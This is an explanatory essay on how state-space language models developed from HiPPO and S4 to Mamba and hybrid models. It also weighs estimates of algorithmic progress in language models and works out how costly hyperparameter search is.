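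This is a recurrent network without the S-curve, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. In the example, the third output is 0.078u₀ + 0.086u₁ + 0.095u₂, and the weights depend only on how long ago each input arrived. That makes the calculation a convolution with a filter as long as the sequence, so a chip can compute all the outputs at once during training. When the model generates text, it switches back to the step-by-step form and has to keep only the latest state.

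| | Attention | State-space model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 tokens | 1 million scores | 1,000 updates of the state |
| Reading 100,000 tokens | 10 billion scores | 100,000 updates of the state |
| Memory needed to write the next token | Keys and values of all earlier tokens | One state of fixed size |

An attention score and a state-space update take different amounts of work, so the counts in one row are not directly comparable. But making a text 100 times longer multiplies the work by 10,000 for attention and by about 100 for a state-space model.

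### The starting matrix

The one-number example has a short memory. After 100 steps, the first input's contribution has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size. A larger state can retain more, but only if A is a suitable matrix.

Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, derived such a matrix mathematically rather than by tuning. To summarise everything a system has received so far in N numbers, they used the coefficients of the polynomial that fits the history most closely. If every past moment counts equally, the first coefficient is the average so far, the second captures the trend, and later ones add finer detail. They got the matrix by working out how these coefficients must change with each new input. For N = 3, its rows are (−1, 0, 0), (−1.73, −2, 0) and (−2.24, −3.87, −3). A special case, the Legendre Memory Unit, already existed and had come from models of spiking neurons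 in biological nervous systems.

*Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (2021) then built deep networks from such equations. One of the standard tests was sequential MNIST, in which a network receives the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time and then has to name the digit. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) reports that replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on this test from 60% to 98%. The earlier paper reports 62% for the random matrix and nearly 99% for HiPPO, but on a harder version of the test that scrambles the order of the pixels. The later paper may have named the wrong test, but the improvement is about the same size in both.

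Gu and colleagues examined the effect more closely on CIFAR-10 photographs, again fed in one pixel at a time. When training could also adjust the starting matrix, networks with random and HiPPO matrices all reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but their accuracies on new images differed by more than 15 percentage points. A researcher whose network learned its examples but did poorly on new ones might well have blamed a lack of data, whereas the badly initialised deep networks of the 1990s and 2000s had failed to learn at all, which pointed to a problem with training.

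State-space models are a clear example of a method that fails without well-chosen starting weights. Ordinary tuning would have been very unlikely to find those weights, because a state of 64 numbers has a matrix of 4,096 entries, and a failed training run doesn't show which ones to change. Researchers knew what to try because the theory came first.

### S4 and the cost of the filter

The 2021 layer worked but was too slow and used too much memory to be usable. To build the filter, it had to multiply by Ā once for every step of the sequence. At width 512, a training step took 141 milliseconds and 13 gigabytes of memory.

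A diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, is easy to raise to a power, because each number on the diagonal is raised separately. But converting the HiPPO matrix to diagonal form involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), where N is the size of the state. For a state of 64 numbers that is about 5 × 10²⁵, and ordinary high-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the calculation is unstable. A faster algorithm proposed with the 2021 layer turned out to be unstable for similar reasons.

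Gu and colleagues noticed that the HiPPO matrix is the sum of a matrix that can be converted safely and a simple correction. They rearranged the calculation so that a standard formula could handle the correction with little computation. The resulting model, S4, ran the same training step in under 5 milliseconds using 34 megabytes of memory.

On the Long Range Arena, six tasks with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 steps, S4 averaged 86.1% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for the transformer and 59.4% for the best of its more efficient variants. (The paper's text still gives an older average for S4 of 80.5%.) In the hardest task, Path-X, the model receives a picture as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether a path connects two markers. S4 reached 96.4% on this task, while every earlier model had done no better than guessing, at 50%.

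Less than a year later, Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, replaced the complicated algorithm with a widely available routine, and their model averaged 87.4%.

### Recall, and code that fits the chip

Language was harder for state-space models. Transformers still predicted text better, and they ran faster despite needing more operations on long sequences. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the gap came from something attention could do that state-space models couldn't, or from the money, tuning and specialised hardware that had gone into transformers, and found evidence for both.

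They tested the networks on two artificial tasks. In the first, the network has to recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the second, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then, given "a", has to answer 2. They also trained 12-layer models of about 125 million weights on web text, all with the same hyperparameters. S4D is a simplified S4, and H3 is their own design.

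| | S4D | Gated state spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol after a marker (guessing: 5%) | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Value paired with a key (guessing: 25%) | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

H3 combines two state-space models by multiplication. The first stores the previous symbol, so the layer can pass on a value only if it follows, for example, an "a". The second stores that value, and a final multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again.

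They then replaced two of the 12 layers with attention. The H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the pure transformer. But the older gated model, which had failed the recall tests, reached 19.8 with the same change. Two attention layers were enough to fix most of the weakness with either kind of state-space layer, and the large hybrids of 2025 and 2026 later took a similar approach.

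Hardware was also a problem, because the convolution did not use the circuits that NVIDIA's A100 chip reserves for matrix multiplication. The chip can do 312 trillion operations a second with those circuits, but only 20 trillion without them at the precision the convolution used. Fu and colleagues wrote FlashConv, which breaks the convolution into matrix multiplications and keeps the data in fast memory on the chip. It made S4 twice as fast on the Long Range Arena and 5.8 times as fast as a transformer.

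### Mamba

S4 treats every input the same way, because A, B, C and Δ don't change from one step to the next. It therefore cannot ignore a filler word such as "um" and hold on to a name. Gu and Dao let the network compute B, C and Δ from the current input. In the simplest case their model reduces to

h_t = (1 − g_t)h_{t−1} + g_t x_t,

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x_t. If g_t is 0, the memory ignores the input; if it is 1, the input replaces the memory. This is the LSTM's gating, with the forget gate tied to the input gate, a simplification that Greff and colleagues had found did no harm.

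In language models of about 350 million weights, perplexity was 10.93 when all three quantities were fixed, 9.81 when only Δ depended on the input, and 8.71 when all three did. Researchers had tried letting Δ vary as early as 2020, but without fixed weights the calculation can't be done as a convolution, and doing it step by step leaves much of a parallel chip idle.

Gu and Dao solved this with a parallel scan. Suppose one step turns the state h into a₁h + b₁, and the next multiplies that by a₂ and adds b₂. Together they turn h into a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single step. A chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 steps in 10 rounds. A second pass of about the same length fills in the states between. Their code kept the large intermediate states in fast on-chip memory and ran up to 20–40 times faster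 than a standard implementation. At that speedup, a month of experiments would have taken well over a year with ordinary code.

Mamba also reported that the HiPPO-derived starting weights did no better than randomly chosen ones on language, with a perplexity of 8.71 for both. A more elaborate start from earlier work was worse, at 9.16. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the test differed from the image experiments and the random values were confined to a simple diagonal form. But the special start may no longer be needed, as happened with layer-wise pretraining in deep networks.

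### Against transformers of equal size

Gu and Dao compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of open transformers trained on the same text for the same number of tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of language and common-sense reasoning.

| Mamba's weights | Mamba | Pythia of similar size | Next larger Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 50.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% |
| 790 million | 57.1% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
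| 1.4 billion | 59.7% | 55.2% | 59.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.3% | 59.1% | 61.7% |

Except at the smallest size, Mamba beat Pythia transformers roughly twice as large or more, but Pythia was not the strongest transformer available. Mamba matched a transformer recipe with the refinements of newer models such as Llama at sizes up to about 1.3 billion weights, and was the first model without attention to do so. This second comparison is fairer, given what Melis and colleagues found when they retuned the LSTM.

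The claimed speedups shrank in the same way. Gu and colleagues had reported that S4 generated text 60 times as fast as a plain transformer that reprocessed the whole text for each new token. Gu and Dao measured a gain of four to five times for Mamba. They also warned that they had tested only small models and that scaling up might bring further engineering problems.

### Mamba-2 and what a fixed memory cannot do

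Mamba-2, released in mid-2024, is less flexible than Mamba but trains faster. It multiplies each state by a single number α between 0 and 1 at every step, whereas Mamba gave each part of the state its own rate of decay. This makes the model closely related to attention, because the influence of an earlier token on a later one is the product of a query and a key, times all the values of α in between. If the product is 2 and α is 0.9 for ten steps, the influence is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7. Chips can compute these influences with matrix multiplications, which speeds up training.

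According to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a post on the website of Mamba co-inventor Tri Dao, the change made training two to eight times faster, and most new architectures switched to it. The developers had reshaped the idea to suit the hardware, as Vaswani and colleagues did with attention scores. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both of Mamba's inventors, acknowledge in *Mamba-3* that the simplification made Mamba-2 worse than its predecessor when both had the same budget for generating text.

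Researchers have since found three weaknesses.

- Copying is hard because the memory has a fixed size. A state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits, so the state can store at most 1,000 random tokens, whereas attention keeps every token. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites a paper from the same year with the title "Repeat after me: Transformers are better than state space models at copying".
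- Mamba-2 cannot keep track of some simple changes. To work out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a memory has to flip at every 1, but multiplying by a positive number never flips a sign. A one-layer LSTM can do it.
- Most of the chip sits idle when the model generates text. Mamba does about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, while NVIDIA's H100 chip can do about 295 in a matrix multiplication.

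Mamba-3, published in March 2026, addresses the second and third of these problems. It can rotate pairs of numbers in its state, so it can track whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s by making a half turn at each one. It also does up to four times as much calculation per step at about the same speed. In its developers' own tests, a version with 1.5 billion weights scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer and 1.9 higher than Mamba-2. The limit on copying comes from limited storage, so better tuning cannot remove it.

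### Hybrids in 2026

The practical answer has been to keep a few attention layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mostly of Mamba-2 layers, which need a constant amount of memory during generation. A small number of attention layers let any token draw directly on any other. The models are also mixtures of experts, so they use only some of their weights for each token. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion weights that uses 3.2 billion for each token.

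Other companies have taken the same route:

- AI21's Jamba can handle 256,000 tokens on a single graphics card, according to the personal blog post *The Post-Transformer Era*.
- IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025. ABI Research, an analyst firm, lists hybrid versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights.
- Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, mix attention with layers related to Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Linear attention drops the softmax, so the network can keep a running total instead of storing every token.

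The largest example is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which NVIDIA released in June. It has 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Based on its own comparison, NVIDIA claims that the model is as accurate as other leading open models and generates text five times as fast. The company credits the hybrid design and two other techniques, so the Mamba layers may account for only part of the gain.

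Pure state-space models are much further from the frontier. *The Post-Transformer Era* reports that Mistral's Codestral Mamba, which has no attention, beat CodeLlama 34B at writing code, but CodeLlama was an older model. Lahoti and colleagues still call the transformer the industry standard, and the Mamba-3 results they emphasise come from models with 1.5 billion weights. A released version, Hugging Face's *Mamba-3 MIMO 895M*, has about 895 million. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architectures of their best models, so a hybrid could already be among them.

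### How an established rival lengthens the wait

Whether state-space models have become competitive depends on which tasks and kinds of model are counted. The table starts from the HiPPO paper of August 2020, because counting from Kalman would add 60 years in which nobody was trying to build a language model this way.

| Milestone | Date | Years after HiPPO |
|---|---|---|
| S4 beats transformers on the Long Range Arena | November 2021 | 1.3 |
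| Mamba matches a strong transformer recipe at small sizes | December 2023 | 3.3 |
| A large hybrid matches leading open models, by NVIDIA's account | June 2026 | 5.8 |
| A pure state-space model matches the best language models | Not yet | – |

By the definition of maturation time used here, the first row is doubtful, because few people outside research care about the Long Range Arena benchmark. The third row is the best candidate, but its competitive system combines the new method with the old one, so the idea is still maturing as a replacement for attention.

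Competition from transformers accounts for some of this wait. A new model in 1997 had to beat other recurrent networks that also ran on ordinary processors, whereas state-space models had to beat transformers on chips with special circuits for the operation transformers use most. State-space models needed FlashConv and the parallel scan before anyone could judge them fairly. Gu and Dao could not complete their comparison with RWKV and RetNet, two other alternatives to attention, on texts of about 8,000 tokens because those models lacked efficient code and ran out of memory.

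Transformers also kept improving. Dao was the lead developer of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute ordinary attention that came out in 2022, and he then had to write code for Mamba that could beat it. Researchers had spent years developing methods for fine-tuning and compressing finished transformers, and Gu and Dao listed as an open question whether these would carry over to Mamba.

Competition from attention doesn't fully explain the interval. The recall failures appeared even in tiny two-layer networks on artificial tasks, where attention had not benefited from expensive tuning. Researchers had to add new components to fix them, as they did when they added the forget gate to the LSTM, and the copying limit remains. Better software and more money could have shortened the interval, though probably not to a few months.

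Ryan Greenblatt expects people to combine any new method with language models early on, and state-space models have followed that course. They are a favourable case for his prediction because their main attraction was doing the same job with less computation. A company could wait until the new layer was reliable, then replace some of the old ones with it. A brain-like algorithm that learned in a fundamentally different way would be harder to mix with a transformer. But if it could do something transformers could not, people would have a reason to use it even before it matched them at predicting text.

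## How much improvement follows the first working version

State-space models kept improving after their first good results. A brain-like algorithm will be near full strength almost as soon as it works if its later gains are small, but its early versions will be weak if those gains combine to a factor of thousands.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought. The first holds that people who try to do something in machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. He loosely associates this view with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and the software tools, hardware and data of 2017, could nearly match the best systems of 2017 within three years. The second holds that there are a great many improvements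 to find, which take many thousands of person-years and together add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first, except for paradigm shifts, in which people switch to a different way of doing things.

Researchers usually express such gains as a saving in computation. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, its gain is 3×.

### Retraining an old image network

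ResNet-50 is a 50-layer image classifier from 2015 that researchers still use as a baseline. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only how it was trained. They blended pairs of training images, lowered the learning rate along a smooth curve, and used a different optimiser and error measure. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that the network labelled correctly with its first guess.

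| Training procedure | Passes through the images | Training image size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2015) | 90 | 224 × 224 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch's standard version | 90 | 224 × 224 | 76.1% |
| New, short | 100 | 160 × 160 | 78.1% |
| New, medium | 300 | 224 × 224 | 79.8% |
| New, long | 600 | 224 × 224 | 80.4% |

PyTorch's version is the fairer baseline because its network includes the same small change to the original that the 2021 team used. Against that baseline, the best new procedure gained 4.3 points. A short procedure achieved nearly half of that gain with less computation than the standard one, because its training images had about half as many pixels. The rest required much longer training. Tripling the depth to 152 layers under standard training added only 2.2 points.

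Six years of better training cut the error by about a fifth. That is useful, but it looks more like nearing a limit than an improvement of orders of magnitude.

Wightman and colleagues also tuned a training procedure for DeiT-S, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50. Each model scored higher than the other under the procedure tuned for it: ResNet-50 by 79.9% to 79.6%, and DeiT-S by 80.4% to 79.2%. The choice of a shared training procedure can therefore change which architecture looks better, which matters for the studies of transformers that use one.

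### Modifications that did not transfer

Researchers proposed many changes to the transformer in the three years after 2017, but the most widely used models adopted few of them. Sharan Narang and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained more than 40 modifications with the same code and recipe, on a model of about 220 million weights, and most brought no improvement. Poor tuning might have explained this, so they ran 25 hyperparameter sweeps on one modification, which still did worse in 23 of them.

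Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and models with 1.2 billion weights. They tested 19 modifications, or 20 by their count, which includes the unmodified baseline. Each model's score was its average on 12 language tests. Three baseline runs with different random starts varied by about 0.2 points, and six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that.

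With 19 comparisons, though, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62% at the usual significance threshold. After a standard correction for this, two modifications were left. One sets attention weights to zero when they fall below the average, which raised the score from 48.3% to 49.2%. With the other, training collapsed in all three attempts on a model with 3 billion weights.

These results favour the first school, but the test put new ideas at a disadvantage because Zhao and colleagues did not tune any modification separately. The ResNet comparison shows how much tuning can matter. Seven promising modifications finished training at 3 billion weights, and all beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, each by more than it had at the smaller size. Some gains may grow with scale, but the larger baseline was trained only once, so an unlucky run could explain part of the difference.

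### Epoch's estimates

The evidence for large gains comes mainly from surveys of existing models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed hundreds of language models. They fitted a statistical model relating performance to size, data and release date, and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. This is the source of the 22,000-fold figure for 2012–2023.

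The transformer's estimated gain was only 7.2×, with a wide range of 3.3× to 45.7×. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the gains over nine years. Many other improvements would have to account for the rest, as the second school expects.

Later estimates are higher but no more certain. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho puts the 2024 figure at 3× a year, with a 95% range of 1.5× to 64×. His team's 2025 analysis gave 6× a year, and an alternative calculation gave 20×. His own guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. That guess includes post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or reasoner.

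Ho acknowledges the weaknesses of these estimates. The 2024 model assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho also notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year implies a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. He suspects that better data and a few algorithms whose advantage grows with scale explain most of that gain.

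### Two large steps and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation. They began by changing one part of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much extra computation the older part needed.

| Newer part | Gain when changed alone |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Adam with weight decay instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
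| Rotary position encoding instead of sine and cosine values | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU, an earlier smooth relative of the ReLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05× |

They then put all the older parts except the optimiser into one model. The separate gains implied that this "retro" transformer would need 3.55 times as much computation, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The gap was 2.7 times when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted trends. They suspect that the old parts suited one another, so removing one at a time did more damage than replacing them all. Multiplying the gains from separate papers will therefore overstate the total.

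The large gains came from elsewhere. Their estimate for 2012–2023 is 3,360×, which combines 352× from moving from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× from correcting how developers scaled transformers, and 2.6× from everything else. The first two gains grow with computation and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Epoch's estimate is 6.5 times larger.

This explains how progress can look steady even when nobody invents anything. If developers adopt the transformer and then only train bigger ones, the transformers' advantage over an LSTM grows every year, and a survey records that growth as better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve when measured against an ordinary transformer of the same period. Forethought, working from an earlier version of their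 figures, reports a gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 when computation grows as it actually did, but only 155× when computation is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The 3,360× depends on the same long extrapolation as the 352×, from experiments that took three days on eight graphics cards. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's scaling exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The team may also have underestimated the gains from later changes. They counted mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed gain of 2×, whereas Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale. One found 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10²⁰.

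### A tuning error that lasted two years

The 3.7× gain came from correcting a hyperparameter, the balance between model size and training text. Training computation is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model means less text. In January 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues concluded that most of any extra computation should go to the model. With 100 times the computation, their rule gives a model 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, which in this example means ten times each. They trained Chinchilla on this principle.

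According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's team went wrong because it used small models, left the weights that represent tokens out of its count of a model's size, and gave every run the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises to its full value. The table applies Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the computation that the 2020 rule wastes.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Computation used, relative to the best split |
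|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× |
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3's budget) | about 11× |

Not every developer followed the rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than the rule recommends. By the same formula, its waste was about 3×.

Byrnes suggests the delay occurred because the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant training several large models with different splits. At GPT-3's size, each of those runs would have cost more than $12 million.

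Cost can't fully explain this, though. At 10²¹ FLOP, following the rule already wasted almost half the computation, and a run of that size costs about 1/300 as much as GPT-3, or roughly $40,000. A team could have compared five splits for about $200,000. People had little reason to pay for the comparison because the published rule fitted its own data well. Developers could make the same kind of mistake with a brain-like algorithm if they choose its settings in small experiments and then scale it up.

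### Byrnes's breakdown and the nanochat check

Byrnes uses this evidence to divide progress in language models since 2018 into categories.

| Category | His estimate |
|---|---|
| The transformer with good hyperparameters | Huge, and larger at greater scale |
| Later changes to the learning algorithm | Probably less than 10× |
| Methods that allow longer texts | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
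| Engineering for particular chips and model sizes | Perhaps 20× over a slapdash first version, or 3× many months later |
| Better training data | Important, but he has no overall figure |
| Training on human feedback, reasoning, images and tools | Important, but not measurable as efficiency |

His 10× estimate includes up to 3× for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes, and 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. The methods for longer texts mostly shrink the store of keys and values. A 2019 method let all the attention heads share one set of keys and values, which made the model somewhat worse. Later methods recovered most of the lost quality.

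Thousands of person-years of engineering can produce no visible gain. One of Byrnes's readers collected figures showing that large training runs achieved 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% from 2022 to 2025. Engineers worked hard throughout, but much of their work only kept efficiency from falling as the chips changed and the clusters grew. Byrnes accepted the point and revised his essay.

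He then checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small open-source language model by Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, engineering 2.5× and better data 8×.

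He chose these four numbers to multiply to exactly 600, so the check shows only that his story is possible. He calls it a sanity check that he did not examine closely. He also writes that he is "not remotely an expert" on the topic and has never trained a language model.

### How much of the gain is data

If Byrnes is right about nanochat, data made the largest single contribution. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this is generally true. He writes that Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, is vastly better than Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, although their architecture and training setup are practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from barely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply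 training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would train old and new recipes on old and new data with the same amount of computation. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of it in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a representative model recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a 12× gain, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×.

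Both figures are close to Byrnes's guesses for nanochat, 8× for data and 5× for learning algorithms. Multiplying the two gains would give 44×, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed a similar shortfall.

The relative importance of data and recipes may also change with scale. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most because their capacity is limited, whereas large models can learn from almost any useful data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small budgets, but leaving it out worked best at large ones. A small experiment may therefore overstate the value of filtering. It also understates the value of better recipes, because much of that value lies in keeping very large training runs stable, which a small experiment cannot measure. Recipes could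 matter more at the frontier than this experiment implies.

### The view from inside a laboratory

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given one of the strongest estimates for the other side. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds savings, often of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×.

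At 4× a year, the gain over seven years would be about 16,000×. Byrnes thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000×, but Byrnes's own list contains nothing close to that. He suspects double-counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× improvement in algorithms, but an outsider who multiplied that by the growth in chips would count the same gain twice.

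Several readers objected that Amodei was giving the rate for 2025, not for the whole period. He also mentioned an earlier estimate of 1.68× a year from 2020, and far more people work on the problem now. Byrnes changed his wording but still doubts that progress sped up much, because the easiest improvements should have come first. Another reader listed techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including Muon, which the reader credits with about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that these techniques fell outside the paper's period, which ends in 2023.

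Amodei has seen training results that his company does not publish, and Byrnes says Amodei knows more about training language models than almost anyone. But Amodei gave a guess without a breakdown, so outsiders can't check how much of it comes from data, engineering or hardware. Published research does not rule out a 4× annual improvement at a leading company in 2025, but it offers little evidence that learning algorithms have improved steadily at that rate since 2018.

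### Why the figures do not line up

Byrnes notes that three well-known estimates give almost the same halving time, between six and eight months, but warns against treating their agreement as confirmation. Epoch's and Amodei's estimates concern the cost of training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model. He thinks running costs fall mainly because companies train small models to imitate increasingly good large ones. The studies of training also differ from one another.

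| Study | What it compares | How it judges a model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wightman and colleagues | Training procedures for one network | Accuracy on photographs | The saving in computation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Modifications under one recipe | Twelve language tests | Tuning for each modification |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published models | Prediction of text | Post-training |
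| Gundlach and colleagues | Architectures and their parts | Prediction of text | Experiments on data, and progress after 2023 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data separately | Ten language tests | Large scale and post-training |

The measured improvement can depend heavily on the metric. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one replacement for the softmax made text prediction only 2.4% worse but lowered the test score by 16 points. Better data, by contrast, can raise test scores a great deal while barely improving the prediction of a fixed body of text. Epoch's 3× a year and Patel and Han's 1.57× therefore measure different things.

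Most of the evidence supports the first school when data, hardware and scale are held fixed. Changes to the transformer's parts since 2017 have cut the computation small models need by between a quarter and two thirds, and most proposed modifications made no difference. The second school has a stronger case if data counts as part of the method, because a decade of collecting, filtering and writing text has produced gains that no single insight could have.

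The LSTM's replacement is harder to classify. By 2017 researchers had worked on LSTMs for two decades, and searches for better cells had found almost nothing. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a different design could do the same job with about 77 times less computation at the scale of the day. Language modeling still had much room to improve, even though LSTMs had little. Byrnes's exception for paradigm shifts covers this case, but it also makes his view harder to refute, since he can class any large later gain as a new paradigm.

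How much a brain-like algorithm would improve after it first works depends largely on which of these gains would recur. Byrnes expects it to learn without a huge store of human text and to need very little computation, so better data and greater scale would add little after the first success. If it did need carefully designed experience, people would have to develop that experience step by step, as they did for language models.

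## What tuning costs and how it is being automated

The gains that follow a first success matter less if that success takes years to reach. Until then, a researcher has to search for a combination of hyperparameter values that makes the idea work. The cost of the search depends on how many training runs it needs, and the time it takes depends on how many of those runs have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

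### The price of a random search

The simplest search tries settings at random. If a fraction p of all combinations works, one trial fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this probability must be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the search needs about 3/p trials. If 5% of combinations work, this estimate gives 60 trials, and the exact answer is 59.

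*Random Search for Hyperparameters*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the same 59 trials and shows that the number is the same for three settings or thirty. About sixty random draws almost always include one of the best 5% of combinations. That is only a ranking, though, and if one combination in a million works, nearly all of the best 5% fail too. Sixty trials are enough when at least 5% of combinations work well, which is more likely for a method that people have used for years than for a new one.

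### Six settings, 174 trials or 3 million

Suppose a method has six settings, and each works in only a tenth of the range a researcher would consider. If all six have to be right before the network learns anything, one combination in a million works, and the search needs about 3 million trials. Training the small language model nanochat costs $73 a run, and at that price the search would cost about $220 million.

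Now suppose the researcher can see an improvement whenever one setting is right, even if the others are still wrong. They can then tune the settings one at a time. Each takes 29 trials for a 95% chance of success, so all six take 174, which would cost less than $13,000. However, the chance of getting all six right is only 74%. Raising that to 95% takes 46 trials per setting, or 276 in total.

The same difference appears with a six-dial combination lock. A thief may need a million tries if nothing happens until the full code is right, but at most 60 if each dial clicks at its correct digit.

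Most methods fall somewhere in between, because some settings depend on each other and others don't.

| Settings that have to be right together | Trials |
|---|---|
| None | 6 × 29 = 174 |
| Two of the six | 299 + 4 × 29 = 415 |
| Three of the six | 2,995 + 3 × 29 = 3,082 |
| All six | about 3 million |

The number of trials depends much more on how strongly the settings interact than on the number of settings. Going from six independent settings to twelve only doubles the trials, to 348, but linking three of the original six requires almost 18 times as many trials as before.

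Deep networks had a link of this kind between starting weights and learning rate. He and his colleagues' 30-layer network made no progress with the older rule for starting weights, so someone who kept that rule and tried many learning rates might have seen only failures. One way to avoid this is to measure something besides the final score. Glorot and Bengio calculated how the size of the signal changes from layer to layer, which shows whether the starting weights are sensible before training begins, whatever the learning rate. Theory can sometimes replace the search altogether, as it did for the thousands of entries in the HiPPO matrix.

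Settings that don't affect the result add no trials to the search. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) includes a version of the formula that leaves them out. If half of each setting's range works, the search needs 11 trials when two settings matter, 191 when six do and 3,067 when ten do.

### Why more machines don't always help

If each round of trials needs the results of the previous round, the shortest possible time is

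time = number of rounds × (length of a run + time to decide what to try next).

Suppose each run takes a day and decisions take no time. On one machine, the 174 trials take 174 days. With 29 machines, the researcher can tune one setting a day and finish in six days. With 1,000 machines it still takes six days if each setting has to wait for the one before. The joint search's 3 million trials don't depend on each other, so they could all run on the same day on 3 million machines. On 1,000 machines they would take about eight years.

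Long training runs make rounds of tuning slow as well as expensive. If a run takes three months, six rounds take a year and a half. More chips can shorten each run only up to a point, because training steps happen in sequence and chips spend more time exchanging data as their number grows.

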